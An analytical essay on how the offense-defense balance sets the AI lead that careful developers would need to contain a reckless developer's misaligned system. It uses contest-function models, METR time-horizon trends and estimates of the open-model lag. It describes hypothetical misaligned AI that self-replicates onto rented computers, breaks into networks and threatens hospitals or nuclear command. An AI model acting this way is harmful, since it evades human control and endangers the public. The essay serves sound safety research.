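# How the offense-defense balance sets the AI lead needed to contain a reckless developer's system

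## What it means to contain a reckless developer's AI, and what a lead is

Several companies are building AI systems that may come to match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Such a system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and if it were capable enough, it could cause a catastrophe. Developers who take this risk seriously (careful developers) may fail to persuade those who do not (reckless developers). One proposal is that the careful developers would then use their own, more capable AI to contain the reckless developers' systems. How far ahead their AI would have to be depends on where the dangerous system acts, because attack is easier in some domains than in others.

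In an invented example, a company called Alder finishes a model in January that can break into corporate networks without human help. Alder spends four months checking the model for misalignment and starts using it in May. A rival, Birch, finishes an equally capable model in July, skips the checks and connects it to the internet that week. Birch's model is misaligned. It copies itself onto rented computers and starts breaking into networks to get more computers. Alder had a six-month lead, but the checks took four months, so it had two months to use a model it trusted before Birch caught up.

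### Two ways to contain

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the idea of containment in a December 2022 blog post, *Racing through a minefield*. He sorted developers and governments into "cautious" and "incautious" actors, and hoped that the cautious ones would always have the collective power to contain the rest. He used "contain" to mean stopping incautious actors from deploying misaligned systems, stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe once deployed, or both.

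Preventing deployment means acting on people, companies and hardware. Karnofsky's version starts with tests for whether a system is dangerous, then moves to voluntary commitments by the leading companies, and then to regulation and treaties. In the most extreme case, governments watch for dangerous projects abroad and stop them with sanctions, cyberattacks or military force. All of this has to happen before deployment, and somebody has to know that Birch exists.

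To prevent catastrophe after deployment, defenders have to work on everything the loose system might touch. They patch the flaws it could exploit, look for its copies, and make it harder for it to earn money or find allies. They can do this without having heard of Birch in advance, but they have to keep it up as long as copies of the system are running.

Preventing reckless deployments and defending against deployed systems can back each other up. If careful developers and their governments stop four in five reckless deployments, and defenders stop nine in ten of the systems that get through, then one attempted deployment in fifty ends in catastrophe. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the two kinds of failure are independent. A reckless developer that has nearly caught up is probably both harder to stop beforehand and harder to defend against afterwards.

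It is debatable whether careful developers need powerful AI to prevent a reckless developer from deploying a system. A government with inspectors and police can close a data center without a superhuman model, provided the data center is on its territory and officials know what is happening inside. But if a system is already running and finds software flaws faster than human teams can fix them, only defenders with comparable tools can keep up. Karnofsky also argued more generally that if cautious actors stay out of AI development altogether, the most powerful systems will probably belong to incautious ones. He listed several defensive uses for AI, including finding and patching security holes, watching for dangerous projects, and research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as intended).

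His title refers to the risk that a careful developer hurrying to stay ahead may deploy a misaligned system of its own, which would then need to be contained. Karnofsky thought the position would be nerve-wracking even if making a powerful system safe took only about 10 percent more effort than making a dangerous one, because so many other developers might skip the extra work. So Alder has to divide its lead between checking its own model and preparing everyone else for Birch's.

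### Three measures of a lead

People who speak of an AI lead may mean any of three quantities.

The most common measure of a lead is time, counted as the months between when the careful developers' AI reaches some level of ability and when the reckless developer's AI does. This is the natural measure for preparation. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the gap in months between the best closed models and the best freely downloadable ones as a window in which defenders can get ready.

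A lead in capability is how much better the careful developers' AI is than the reckless developer's on the same day. This matters once the two systems work against each other. Evaluators measure it on several scales. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's testing center, CAISI, uses a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

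The remaining measure is resources, meaning chips, money, and the number of copies of a system each side can run at once. It can differ sharply from the other two. Epoch AI estimates that the US company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released the following January. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher (148.2 against 147.4) with about 1/86 of the computation. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, half a year of better methods made up for a very large difference in computation.

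Running costs can favor the side that is behind. For one of its simulated attacks, AISI put the price of a long run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, and at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The same budget pays for about seventy attempts with DeepSeek's model or one with Anthropic's. These are list prices, and each DeepSeek attempt is worth less because the model did not get as far into the simulated network. Still, a reckless developer that is months behind in ability can run more attempts than a careful one.

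### Why a month is worth more when progress is faster

Suppose both sides move along the same curve of improvement, with the reckless developer *L* months behind, and suppose that ability on some scale doubles every *D* months. The careful developer's ability is then

2^(*L*/*D*)

times the reckless developer's. The same *L* gives a larger ratio when *D* is small.

The best-known estimate of *D* comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) revised its method in January, it noted that its original data showed the best models' horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,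 Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Lead | Ratio of time horizons, doubling every 7 months | Ratio, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

At the current pace, the length of the tasks AI models can handle doubles about 3.3 times a year. If the leader's model can handle tasks that take a person 20 hours, a model a year behind can handle two-hour tasks. At the older pace, it could have handled tasks of about six hours.

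The calendar time is the same in both columns, though. A hospital that needs five months to replace its old servers still needs five months, however steep METR's trend is. Faster progress means that a lead of a given length brings a larger advantage in fighting Birch's model, but no more time to replace servers. It also means that a reckless developer with a tenth of the leader's ability is now one year behind, rather than almost two at the older pace.

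The doubling time used in the conversion looks reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons of individual models were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. This matters less for a lead, since an error that multiplies both sides' horizons by the same number does not change their ratio. However, METR may have used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not check and that could change the doubling time.

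A tenfold ratio between time horizons also need not always represent the same difference in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI developers than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are factors of ten. The leading models of 2026 are well past that range, and Fithian found the relation close to a straight line outside it, so the distortion is probably modest for present leads. Nobody has measured how much defensive strength a tenfold longer time horizon gives, and METR's tasks are mostly software work with no opponent.

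### How large leads are now

The gaps between the top developers are small. Up to May 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's best model at 159.4, Google's at 156.6, Anthropic's at 156.2 and Meta's at 155.1. Epoch's margins of error are wider than the difference between the highest and lowest of these scores. Epoch equates 8 points with about four months, so the gap between first and fourth, if real, was about two months. If one of these companies turned out to be the reckless one, the others would have a lead of weeks.

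More estimates exist for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models matter here because a reckless developer can take the best one, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored, without training anything. Because the original developer can never withdraw the copies, as AISI points out, nobody can prevent a dangerous model from being deployed once it has been released this way.

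*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These numbers depend on when models are released. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Epoch AI put the average lag for the first months of 2026 at four months.

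The lag seems to be longer for breaking into computers. In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. CAISI likewise judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this second comparison less, because it has few such networks and because a model that stalls partway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lead appeared to be shrinking. But in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind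 on cyber* put Z.ai's next model six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. The two groups use different tests, and the results do not settle whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the most direct estimate in terms of task length. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which it converts to a task-length ratio of 1.74. That conversion assumes that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With METR's later figure of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both of Mozilla's trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though short trends in this field have often not lasted.

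None of these estimates include unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the true lead is longer than the public one. Private progress may also have sped up. METR had unusual access to one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. A developer whose AI speeds up its research in this way may extend its lead. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information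 that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy protects a lead, but it makes planning harder because others cannot tell how large the lead is.

Based on public figures, careful developers with the best closed models are roughly three to seven months ahead of anyone who can run an open model. At METR's current doubling time, that lead means the closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 3.8 times as long as the open models can.

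### The lead that containment requires

Whether a lead of three to seven months is enough depends on the required lead, which is the smallest lead that keeps the chance of catastrophe below a stated limit. The required lead depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend, relative to the attacker, to hold the attacker's chance of success to a given level.

The usual intuition about how the offense-defense balance affects the required lead consists of three claims. Where defense is easier, the required lead shrinks, perhaps to nothing, in which case Alder could contain Birch's model with one that is no better. Where offense is easier, the required lead grows without bound as the attacker's advantage grows. If a single successful attack would be catastrophic, there may be no sufficient lead, because some attacks might succeed however capable the defender's AI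 became.

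## What the offense-defense balance measures, and whether it exists

Political scientists developed the idea of an offense-defense balance to explain why countries that want peace sometimes go to war. Robert Jervis gave the best-known version in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that when one country arms to protect itself, its neighbors become less safe and arm in turn. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when taking territory is easier than holding it. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns made holding territory much easier. Jervis thought that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's land, which would have threatened neither side.

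Jervis asked whether a country has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann turned this question into a definition in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to beat $1 billion of defending forces, the ratio is 3 and defense has the advantage.

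The balance that matters for containment is this ratio turned upside down, with a limit *p* on the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker spends *a* and the defender needs at least *d* to stay within the limit, the balance is

*d*/*a*

and a value above 1 means that offense has the advantage. The value can change with *p*, and also with *a*: in a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, it shifts as both sides spend more.

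### What has to be fixed before the ratio has a value

The ratio depends heavily on what the attacker is trying to do. For example, Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, estimated that Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment, probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and set the Iranian program back by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence, because to damage the centrifuges without being noticed, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers ran them, and that kind of knowledge is mostly not stored on computers. Breaking into an office network and copying files is much cheaper, so an attacker can face a much better ratio for theft than for sabotage, even against the same country in the same year.

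Slayton's estimate is nearly a decade old, and skilled labor made up most of the cost for both the attacker and the defender. AI that does the work of hackers and system administrators changes both costs, and nobody has recalculated the estimate.

The measured balance also depends on what counts as a successful defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked one another's machines while protecting their own. Under the stricter definitions of defense, which required the protected service to stay available, the success rates of defense and of break-ins did not differ significantly. Without that requirement, a defender could simply switch the machine off, which a hospital usually cannot do.

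Skill also affects the apparent balance. Slayton attributes most of the apparent advantage of offense in cyberspace to attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly points out that models in which investment ends up favoring the defender assume that defenders do invest. If a defender spends nothing, an attacker who spends a little will win, whatever the technology.

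The older literature never settled whether to measure the balance by best use or actual behavior. Glaser and Kaufmann wanted to define it by what both sides could achieve if they used the available technology as well as possible. The political scientist James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), thought the choice should depend on the purpose, with best use suited to judging a technology and actual behavior to judging a particular conflict. An estimate of the required lead has to put actual behavior first, because if hospitals take five months to install a patch, Birch's model will encounter hospitals that are five months behind. The best-practice figure is still useful, because the gap between the two figures is how much Alder could gain by helping hospitals use what already exists.

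The offense-defense balance can depend as much on the acceptable chance of failure as on the technology. Suppose an attacker spends $1 million on an attack that is certain to succeed if there is no defense, and each $1 million of defense halves its chance of success. Reducing that chance to one in two costs the defender $1 million, so the ratio of defensive to offensive spending is 1. Reducing it to one in eight costs $3 million, and to about one in a thousand, $10 million. Someone who can tolerate frequent break-ins would therefore call this technology balanced, while someone guarding against a catastrophe would say it favors offense ten to one.

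### Strength, timing and frequency

People often say that offense has the advantage when they mean that the attacker is stronger. Fearon uses the German tank as an example. Conventional wisdom holds that tanks favored the offense in the 1930s, when few generals outside Germany understood how to use them. By the 1970s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had tanks along their shared border, and analysts thought the defense was dominant there. If the defense would also have had the advantage in the 1930s had every army used tanks well, then Germany had greater power, but the offense-defense balance had not shifted toward offense.

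The same distinction separates a lead from the balance. If Alder's model is twice as capable as Birch's, that lead describes their relative strength, and the balance determines whether it is enough. The claim that "the good AI will beat the bad AI because it is smarter" covers only relative strength.

Jervis treated the advantage of moving first as a separate aspect of the balance. It concerns whether a country, with the forces it already has, does better to strike or to wait. The answer doesn't always match the cost ratio. Fearon notes that nuclear weapons favor the defense if a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but that bombers crowded onto exposed airfields invite a first strike. Speed may matter in this way against Birch's model. Removing it from ten rented computers is much easier than removing it from ten thousand, so defenders gain a lot by acting in the first hour.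 This is a reason to detect the model early, but it doesn't determine what a hospital must spend to keep it out.

The balance also can't be inferred from how often attacks happen. Fearon found that in Europe since 1648, as military technology and organization changed, war seemed to be *less* frequent when offense was stronger. Between 1648 and 1789, wars were common and dragged on for years without a decision, which he took as a sign that defense was dominant. Between 1815 and 1914, they were rarer, shorter and more decisive. His explanation is that a ruler who starts a decisive war may lose the throne, whereas an indecisive war at the border is fairly safe for him. Fearon called the overall record mixed, since nuclear weapons and distance both favor the defense and are both associated with peace. But if attackers hold back when attacks become easier, a quiet period is weak evidence about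 the balance.

### The objection that there is no single balance

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the blog The Course Correct, goes further and lists the idea of a single balance as its first misconception. In its example, which uses three invented countries, Countryland wants half of mountainous Nationplace, and the attack would cost it three times what the defense would cost Nationplace. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the costs are equal, because Nationplace's small population cannot cover the whole territory. Against Stateground, which is more exposed, attacking costs half as much as defending. If Nationplace invades Countryland instead, its attack costs a sixth of what Countryland must spend on defense. A change in the goal, the opponent or who attacks can therefore change the ratio without any new technology.

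Improving one of these ratios can also worsen another. Countryland builds walls along both borders, so Nationplace can no longer invade cheaply. But Stateground has a secret stock of biological weapons, which it had never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that risk, leaving Countryland safer from invasion but more exposed to a biological attack. The Course Correct tries averaging the ratios across the two conflicts and gets a result that favors offense, but concedes that nobody knows the right way to combine them.

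This seriously weakens general claims like "AI favors defense". Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view by looking at the technology, finding that one AI system can favor offense in one application and defense in another. Even a claim about a single domain may be too broad. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean toward the view that offense has the advantage in cyberspace but have no consensus, while the journal article *Deception and Detection* argues that defense has more to gain from AI automation. Some of this disagreement probably arises because scholars are considering different operations. Slayton advises dropping claims about cyberspace as a whole and discussing only specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries.

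The objection doesn't rule out a ratio for one kind of attack on one kind of target, because it relies on such ratios itself. For example, it could be true or false that keeping a particular attacker out of a regional hospital's patient records costs four dollars for each dollar the attacker spends. But we can't assume from this that the same ratio holds for power stations, or for hospitals facing an attacker who wants to destroy equipment.

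The direction of attack also matters for containment, because careful developers are not always the defenders. When Birch's model attacks a hospital, Alder is helping the defense. When Alder and its government try to shut Birch's data center or hunt down copies of the model, they are the attackers, and a different ratio applies. The Course Correct mentions a confrontation with a misaligned autonomous system as a case in which defenders may feel pressure to strike first. In a domain where Birch's model can easily break into other systems, others could also have an easy time breaking into the computers it runs on.

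### Has the balance ever changed much?

New technology also may not move these ratios enough to matter. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that it usually has not, and that anyone who expects AI to be an exception has the burden of proof. He gave three kinds of evidence.

The first is from computing, which has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Viruses and ransomware have stayed a limited problem, and no country has gained a decisive advantage, though someone told in the 1970s that terrorists would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced might have predicted disaster. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or roughly fivefold in total. Tabarrok considered this about what one would expect from a growing economy that was moving online. In biology, the cost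 of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the harm they did. Deaths in war, as a share of world population, show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to airstrikes.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The balance is specific to a pair of opponents and what they are fighting over, while a worldwide death rate combines thousands of such pairs. A stronger defense can even raise the death toll by making wars longer, as in the First World War. The formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) supports him here. In the model, two countries choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense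 is very strong and worst when the balance is in between, because they arm heavily and their wars are long. When offense is very strong, wars are likely but short, and the countries do somewhat better than in the middle case. Two very different balances can therefore produce the same amount of harm, so the line on Tabarrok's graph could stay flat even if the balance shifted a lot.

His cyber evidence has a similar weakness, because people put valuable things online only if they can protect them. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, helped defenders so much that banks and shops could do business over the internet. This big shift toward defense made the internet much larger, but the share of it lost to crime need not have changed.

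The biological evidence is the weakest of the three. Reading genomes is only one of the tasks involved in making a pathogen. And a terrorist group won't attack with a weapon it can't afford, whether the weapon costs a thousand times too much or a hundred. The number of attacks could therefore stay flat while weapons get much cheaper, until a group can afford one.

O'Keefe also used the war data against Tabarrok, noting that the deadliest conflicts have become deadlier, but this argument was less convincing. A reader replied that wars used to be local and uncorrelated, so although the English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population, it barely affected world totals, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. O'Keefe accepted the point.

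His better argument is that the long-run average is the wrong measure, because a later return to the normal balance does not help a society that has already been conquered. Tabarrok's graph uses a logarithmic scale, which makes even very large swings look modest, and one large enough swing would be enough for a catastrophe.

Tabarrok's later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance*, helps explain why the swings end. When oil doubles from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker that can use $150 of vegetable oil instead will switch, so its costs rise by half instead of doubling. Defenders substitute too. If cheap drones make it easy to kill people outdoors, people at risk will spend less time outdoors. A new weapon's first effect is therefore larger than its lasting effect. This seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust forecasts that give attackers a new tool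 and assume no one else adapts. But substitution takes time, and until defenders have finished, they face the full first effect. A lead is useful largely because it lets them finish before the attack comes.

### Whether a misaligned AI has anything to defend

Tabarrok's original explanation for the stability was that attackers are nearly always defenders too. An invading army has to hold the territory it takes, and hackers need to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also exposes its users to attack, which gives them a reason to look for a defense.

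This may not carry over to a misaligned AI. Human attackers have almost always wanted a habitable world afterwards, but an AI might not need one. O'Keefe gives the example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to spend enormous sums on sealed buildings and might die anyway, while the AI would need no protection because it does not breathe.

How far the example applies depends on whether the AI still needs people. As long as human workers run the power stations and replace failed parts in data centers, a system that must keep operating to achieve its goal loses a great deal by killing them. That restraint would disappear if there were enough robots to do this work, or if the system's goal did not require it to survive. Suicide attacks show that even people do not always put their own survival first.

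More of Tabarrok's argument holds on computer networks. Birch's model has to keep the machines it runs on, and it pays for them from accounts that someone can freeze. If it breaks into hospitals through a flaw in a common operating system, its own rented computers may have the same flaw. But it has much less to protect than its opponents. A hospital needs nearly all its systems working every day, while the model may need only one surviving copy and enough hardware to start again. Birch the company is easier to restrain than its model because it has staff, offices and a bank balance, so threats of retaliation are more useful before deployment than after.

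One of O'Keefe's readers doubted that human wars are any guide, and suggested considering what people have done to rainforests, buffalo and rats instead. O'Keefe agreed that relations between species might be the better model in the extreme case. He still thought offense-defense reasoning was useful for some questions, such as when people could keep an AI from seizing command of nuclear weapons. That question has a specific attacker, target and goal, so it can have an answer even if human history offers no close parallel.

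### A statement precise enough to give a lead

For the hospital example, a usable statement might start with two assumptions: Birch's model has $1 million a month to spend on computing, and regional hospitals install patches as quickly as they do now, with help from Alder's model. The question is then how much the hospitals must spend, and how many months they need beforehand, to keep below 1 percent the chance that Birch's model shuts down emergency care in any of them during the next year.

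The limit has to cover all the hospitals over the whole year, because an attacker that costs little to run will try many times. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one of seventy will succeed.

The statement also has to include how much each side can spend, or we can't work out the required lead from the ratio. Suppose the hospitals must spend ten dollars for each of the attacker's. If they and their governments can spend a hundred times as much as Birch's model, they can defend themselves without better AI. If they can spend only twice as much, each dollar has to be five times as effective, and using a more capable model is one possible way to achieve that.

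Time has to be measured separately from cost because spending more saves time only up to a point. If a hospital needs five months to replace its servers and Birch is two months behind, the hospital will be exposed for three months, even if the cost ratio favors defense.

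## From balance to required lead: a model with numbers

The hospitals' problem involves the attacker's strength, the defenders' strength, and the chance of failure the defenders will accept. Economists relate such quantities with a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's probability of success based on the two sides' efforts. We can set that probability to the highest risk the defenders will accept and solve for the lead they need.

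### The formula

The most common contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. His 1980 essay *Efficient Rent-Seeking* dealt with people who spend money competing for a prize, such as a favor from the government. Spending more makes winning likelier, but not certain. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes Tullock's rule for two rivals as

*P*₁/*P*₂ = (*C*₁/*C*₂)^*m*

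where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the rivals' efforts and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are their chances of winning. If *m* is 1, a company that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of two to one.

Tullock's rule treats a unit of effort as equally useful to both sides. To allow for an offense-defense balance, we need the version in which each side has its own effectiveness coefficient, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, write out. Only the ratio of the two coefficients affects the result. Call that ratio θ, and let *r* be the defender's strength divided by the attacker's. The attacker then succeeds with probability

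*P* = 1/(1 + θ*r*^*m*)

When the two sides are equally strong, the odds against the attacker are θ to 1, so a θ above 1 favors defense. The exponent *m* determines how much a difference in strength changes the odds.

To hold the attacker's chance to a limit ε, the defender needs

*r* = ((1 − ε)/(εθ))^(1/*m*)

This ratio of strengths is the required lead. If both sides buy strength at the same price, it also equals the balance *d*/*a* (the defender's necessary spending divided by the attacker's) at that limit.

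Suppose the limit is 1 percent and *m* is 1. If θ is 99, *r* is 1, so Alder can contain Birch's model with an equally strong one. If θ is 1, Alder's side needs 99 times the strength of Birch's model, and if θ is 0.01, it needs 9,900 times. If *m* is 2, the three ratios become 1, about 10 and about 100. These values of θ and *m* are illustrative.

In the middle case, where θ is 1 and neither offense nor defense has an advantage, equal AI is not enough for containment because the defender would lose half the time. The required ratio of 99 comes entirely from the 1 percent limit on risk. With a limit of 10 percent the ratio would be 9, and with a limit of 0.1 percent it would be 999.

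### How sharply strength decides the outcome

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random amount of luck, and that the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues describe *m* as a measure of noise. As *m* approaches zero, the outcome becomes a matter of pure chance, and as *m* grows toward infinity, the stronger side always wins.

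Board games between AI players provide some of the few measurements of *m*. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play the strategy game Hex. A player with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two-thirds of the time, which matches the formula when *m* is 1.

Jones credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out that a very simple model gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and whoever holds the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. The same reasoning produces Tullock's rule for any two quantities, with *m* equal to 1. Each player may have a pool of strategies proportional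 in size to its computation, with the best strategy deciding the game, though Jones warned that the match could be a coincidence. In this model, a θ of 99 would mean that the defender draws 99 numbers for every one the attacker draws.

The exponent varies between games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that the formula also fits Connect Four and Pentago, with *m* at about 0.55. They calculated about 1.3 for Hex from Jones's own data and couldn't explain the difference. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also follows a power law, at least in part, in Oware and Checkers. With θ at 1 and a limit of 1 percent, an exponent of 1.3 requires a ratio of 34, and an exponent of 0.55 requires more than 4,000. An error in *m* can therefore change the required ratio as much as a large error in the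 balance.

These exponents are for training computation in games with fixed rules, and nobody has measured *m* for an AI breaking into a hospital. There are hints that it could be much higher. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while its GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. If a modest difference in ability turns certain failure into certain success, *m* is large. With *m* at 10 and θ at 1, a defender 1.6 times as strong as the attacker loses 1 percent of the time, and a defender weaker by the same factor loses 99 percent of the time.

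Another possible explanation for AISI's result is that the network had a fixed level of difficulty and only the newer model was good enough to break in. Jia and colleagues include a variant for this kind of case, which adds a constant to the denominator so that the contest can end in a draw. A draw is as good as a win for a defender such as a hospital. With the constant, a weak attacker can fail even when nobody is actively opposing it, which the simpler formula rules out.

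### Ratios or differences

Hirshleifer thought that in many conflicts the difference between the two sides' efforts matters, rather than the ratio. In that version, the attacker's chance is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(*k*(*D* − *A*)))

where *A* and *D* are the attacker's and defender's efforts and *k* plays a role similar to *m*. He expected the ratio version to suit an open battlefield where both sides have full information, and the difference version to suit conflicts with hiding places, poor information and fatigue.

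The choice affects how the required lead changes over time. With *k* at 0.04, which Hirshleifer used for one of his curves, the defender needs 115 more units of effort than the attacker to hold it to 1 percent. That means 215 units against an attacker with 100, or about twice as many, but 1,115 against an attacker with 1,000, which is only 12 percent more. If this version were right, a fixed ratio would become more than enough as both sides grew.

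Birch's model is scattered across rented computers that nobody has fully mapped, so containing it looks more like Hirshleifer's second kind of conflict. But the difference version gives an attacker that makes no effort a 1.8 percent chance of success against a defender with 100 units. Hirshleifer wanted this property because a country that surrenders may still keep something. A model that attacks nothing can't break in, though, so the ratio version seems the better starting point here.

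The two versions also differ mainly in the scale they use to measure strength. Jia and colleagues note that taking logarithms of effort turns one into the other. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. A 400-point difference means odds of ten to one, whatever the two ratings are, so holding an opponent to a 1 percent chance of winning takes a lead of about 800 points.

### From ratios to months

If ability doubles every *D* months (*D* now stands for time instead of effort) and strength in the contest grows in proportion to ability, the required lead in months is

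*L* = *D* × log₂ *r*

A ratio of 99 is 6.6 doublings, and a ratio of 9,900 is 13.3. The table uses a limit of 1 percent and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is the figure from Kinniment and colleagues for the length of task that AI can handle.

| θ | Required ratio, *m* = 1 | Lead | Required ratio, *m* = 2 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| 1 | 99 | 24 months | 10 | 12 months |
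| 0.01 | 9,900 | 48 months | 100 | 24 months |

When *m* is 1, each tenfold shift toward offense adds about 12 months to the required lead, as does each tenfold cut in the limit once the limit is small.

The current lead over open models (three to seven months, or a ratio between 1.8 and 3.8) is far short of most of these figures. If θ and *m* are both 1, each attack would succeed between 21 and 36 percent of the time. To reduce that to 1 percent with the same lead, defenders would need a θ between about 26 and 56, or between about 7 and 31 if *m* is 2.

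Contests between AI agents allow a very rough guess at θ for break-ins. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that in the 23 contests *Cybersecurity AI* analyzed, attacking agents got a first foothold in 28.3 percent of cases, while defending agents patched 54.3 percent of the flaws. If we treat the two sides as equally strong, a 28.3 percent success rate means a θ of about 2.5. The required ratio for a 1 percent limit is then 39, which is 5.3 doublings or 19 months. A first foothold falls far short of a catastrophe, so the θ for shutting down a hospital could be higher. It could also be lower if defenders have to keep their services running.

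If ten times the budget gives ten times the strength, defenders with ten times the budget of Birch's model can subtract a year from the leads in the table (with *m* at 1). The attacker can also use more computation to make up for a weaker model. In Hex, Jones found that a player with a tenth of the training could play equally well by using about fifteen times as much computation to choose its moves. A reckless developer with an older model and many rented chips may therefore be less far behind than the model's age suggests.

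### Why a benchmark is not a measure of strength

The conversion to months assumes that an AI that can handle tasks twice as long is also twice as strong in a contest, but there is no particular reason why this should be so. If strength grew with the square root of task length, a 99-fold advantage in strength would need a 9,801-fold advantage in task length, and the required lead at θ = 1 would be 48 months instead of 24. If strength grew with the square of task length, the required lead would be 12 months.

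Attack and defense may also improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on several measures, but cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. Defense is often harder to check than attack, because an attacker learns at once whether it has broken in, while a hospital can't easily confirm that nobody else could. If this makes it easier to train models to attack than to defend, θ will fall as AI improves, even if the careful developers' lead in months stays the same.

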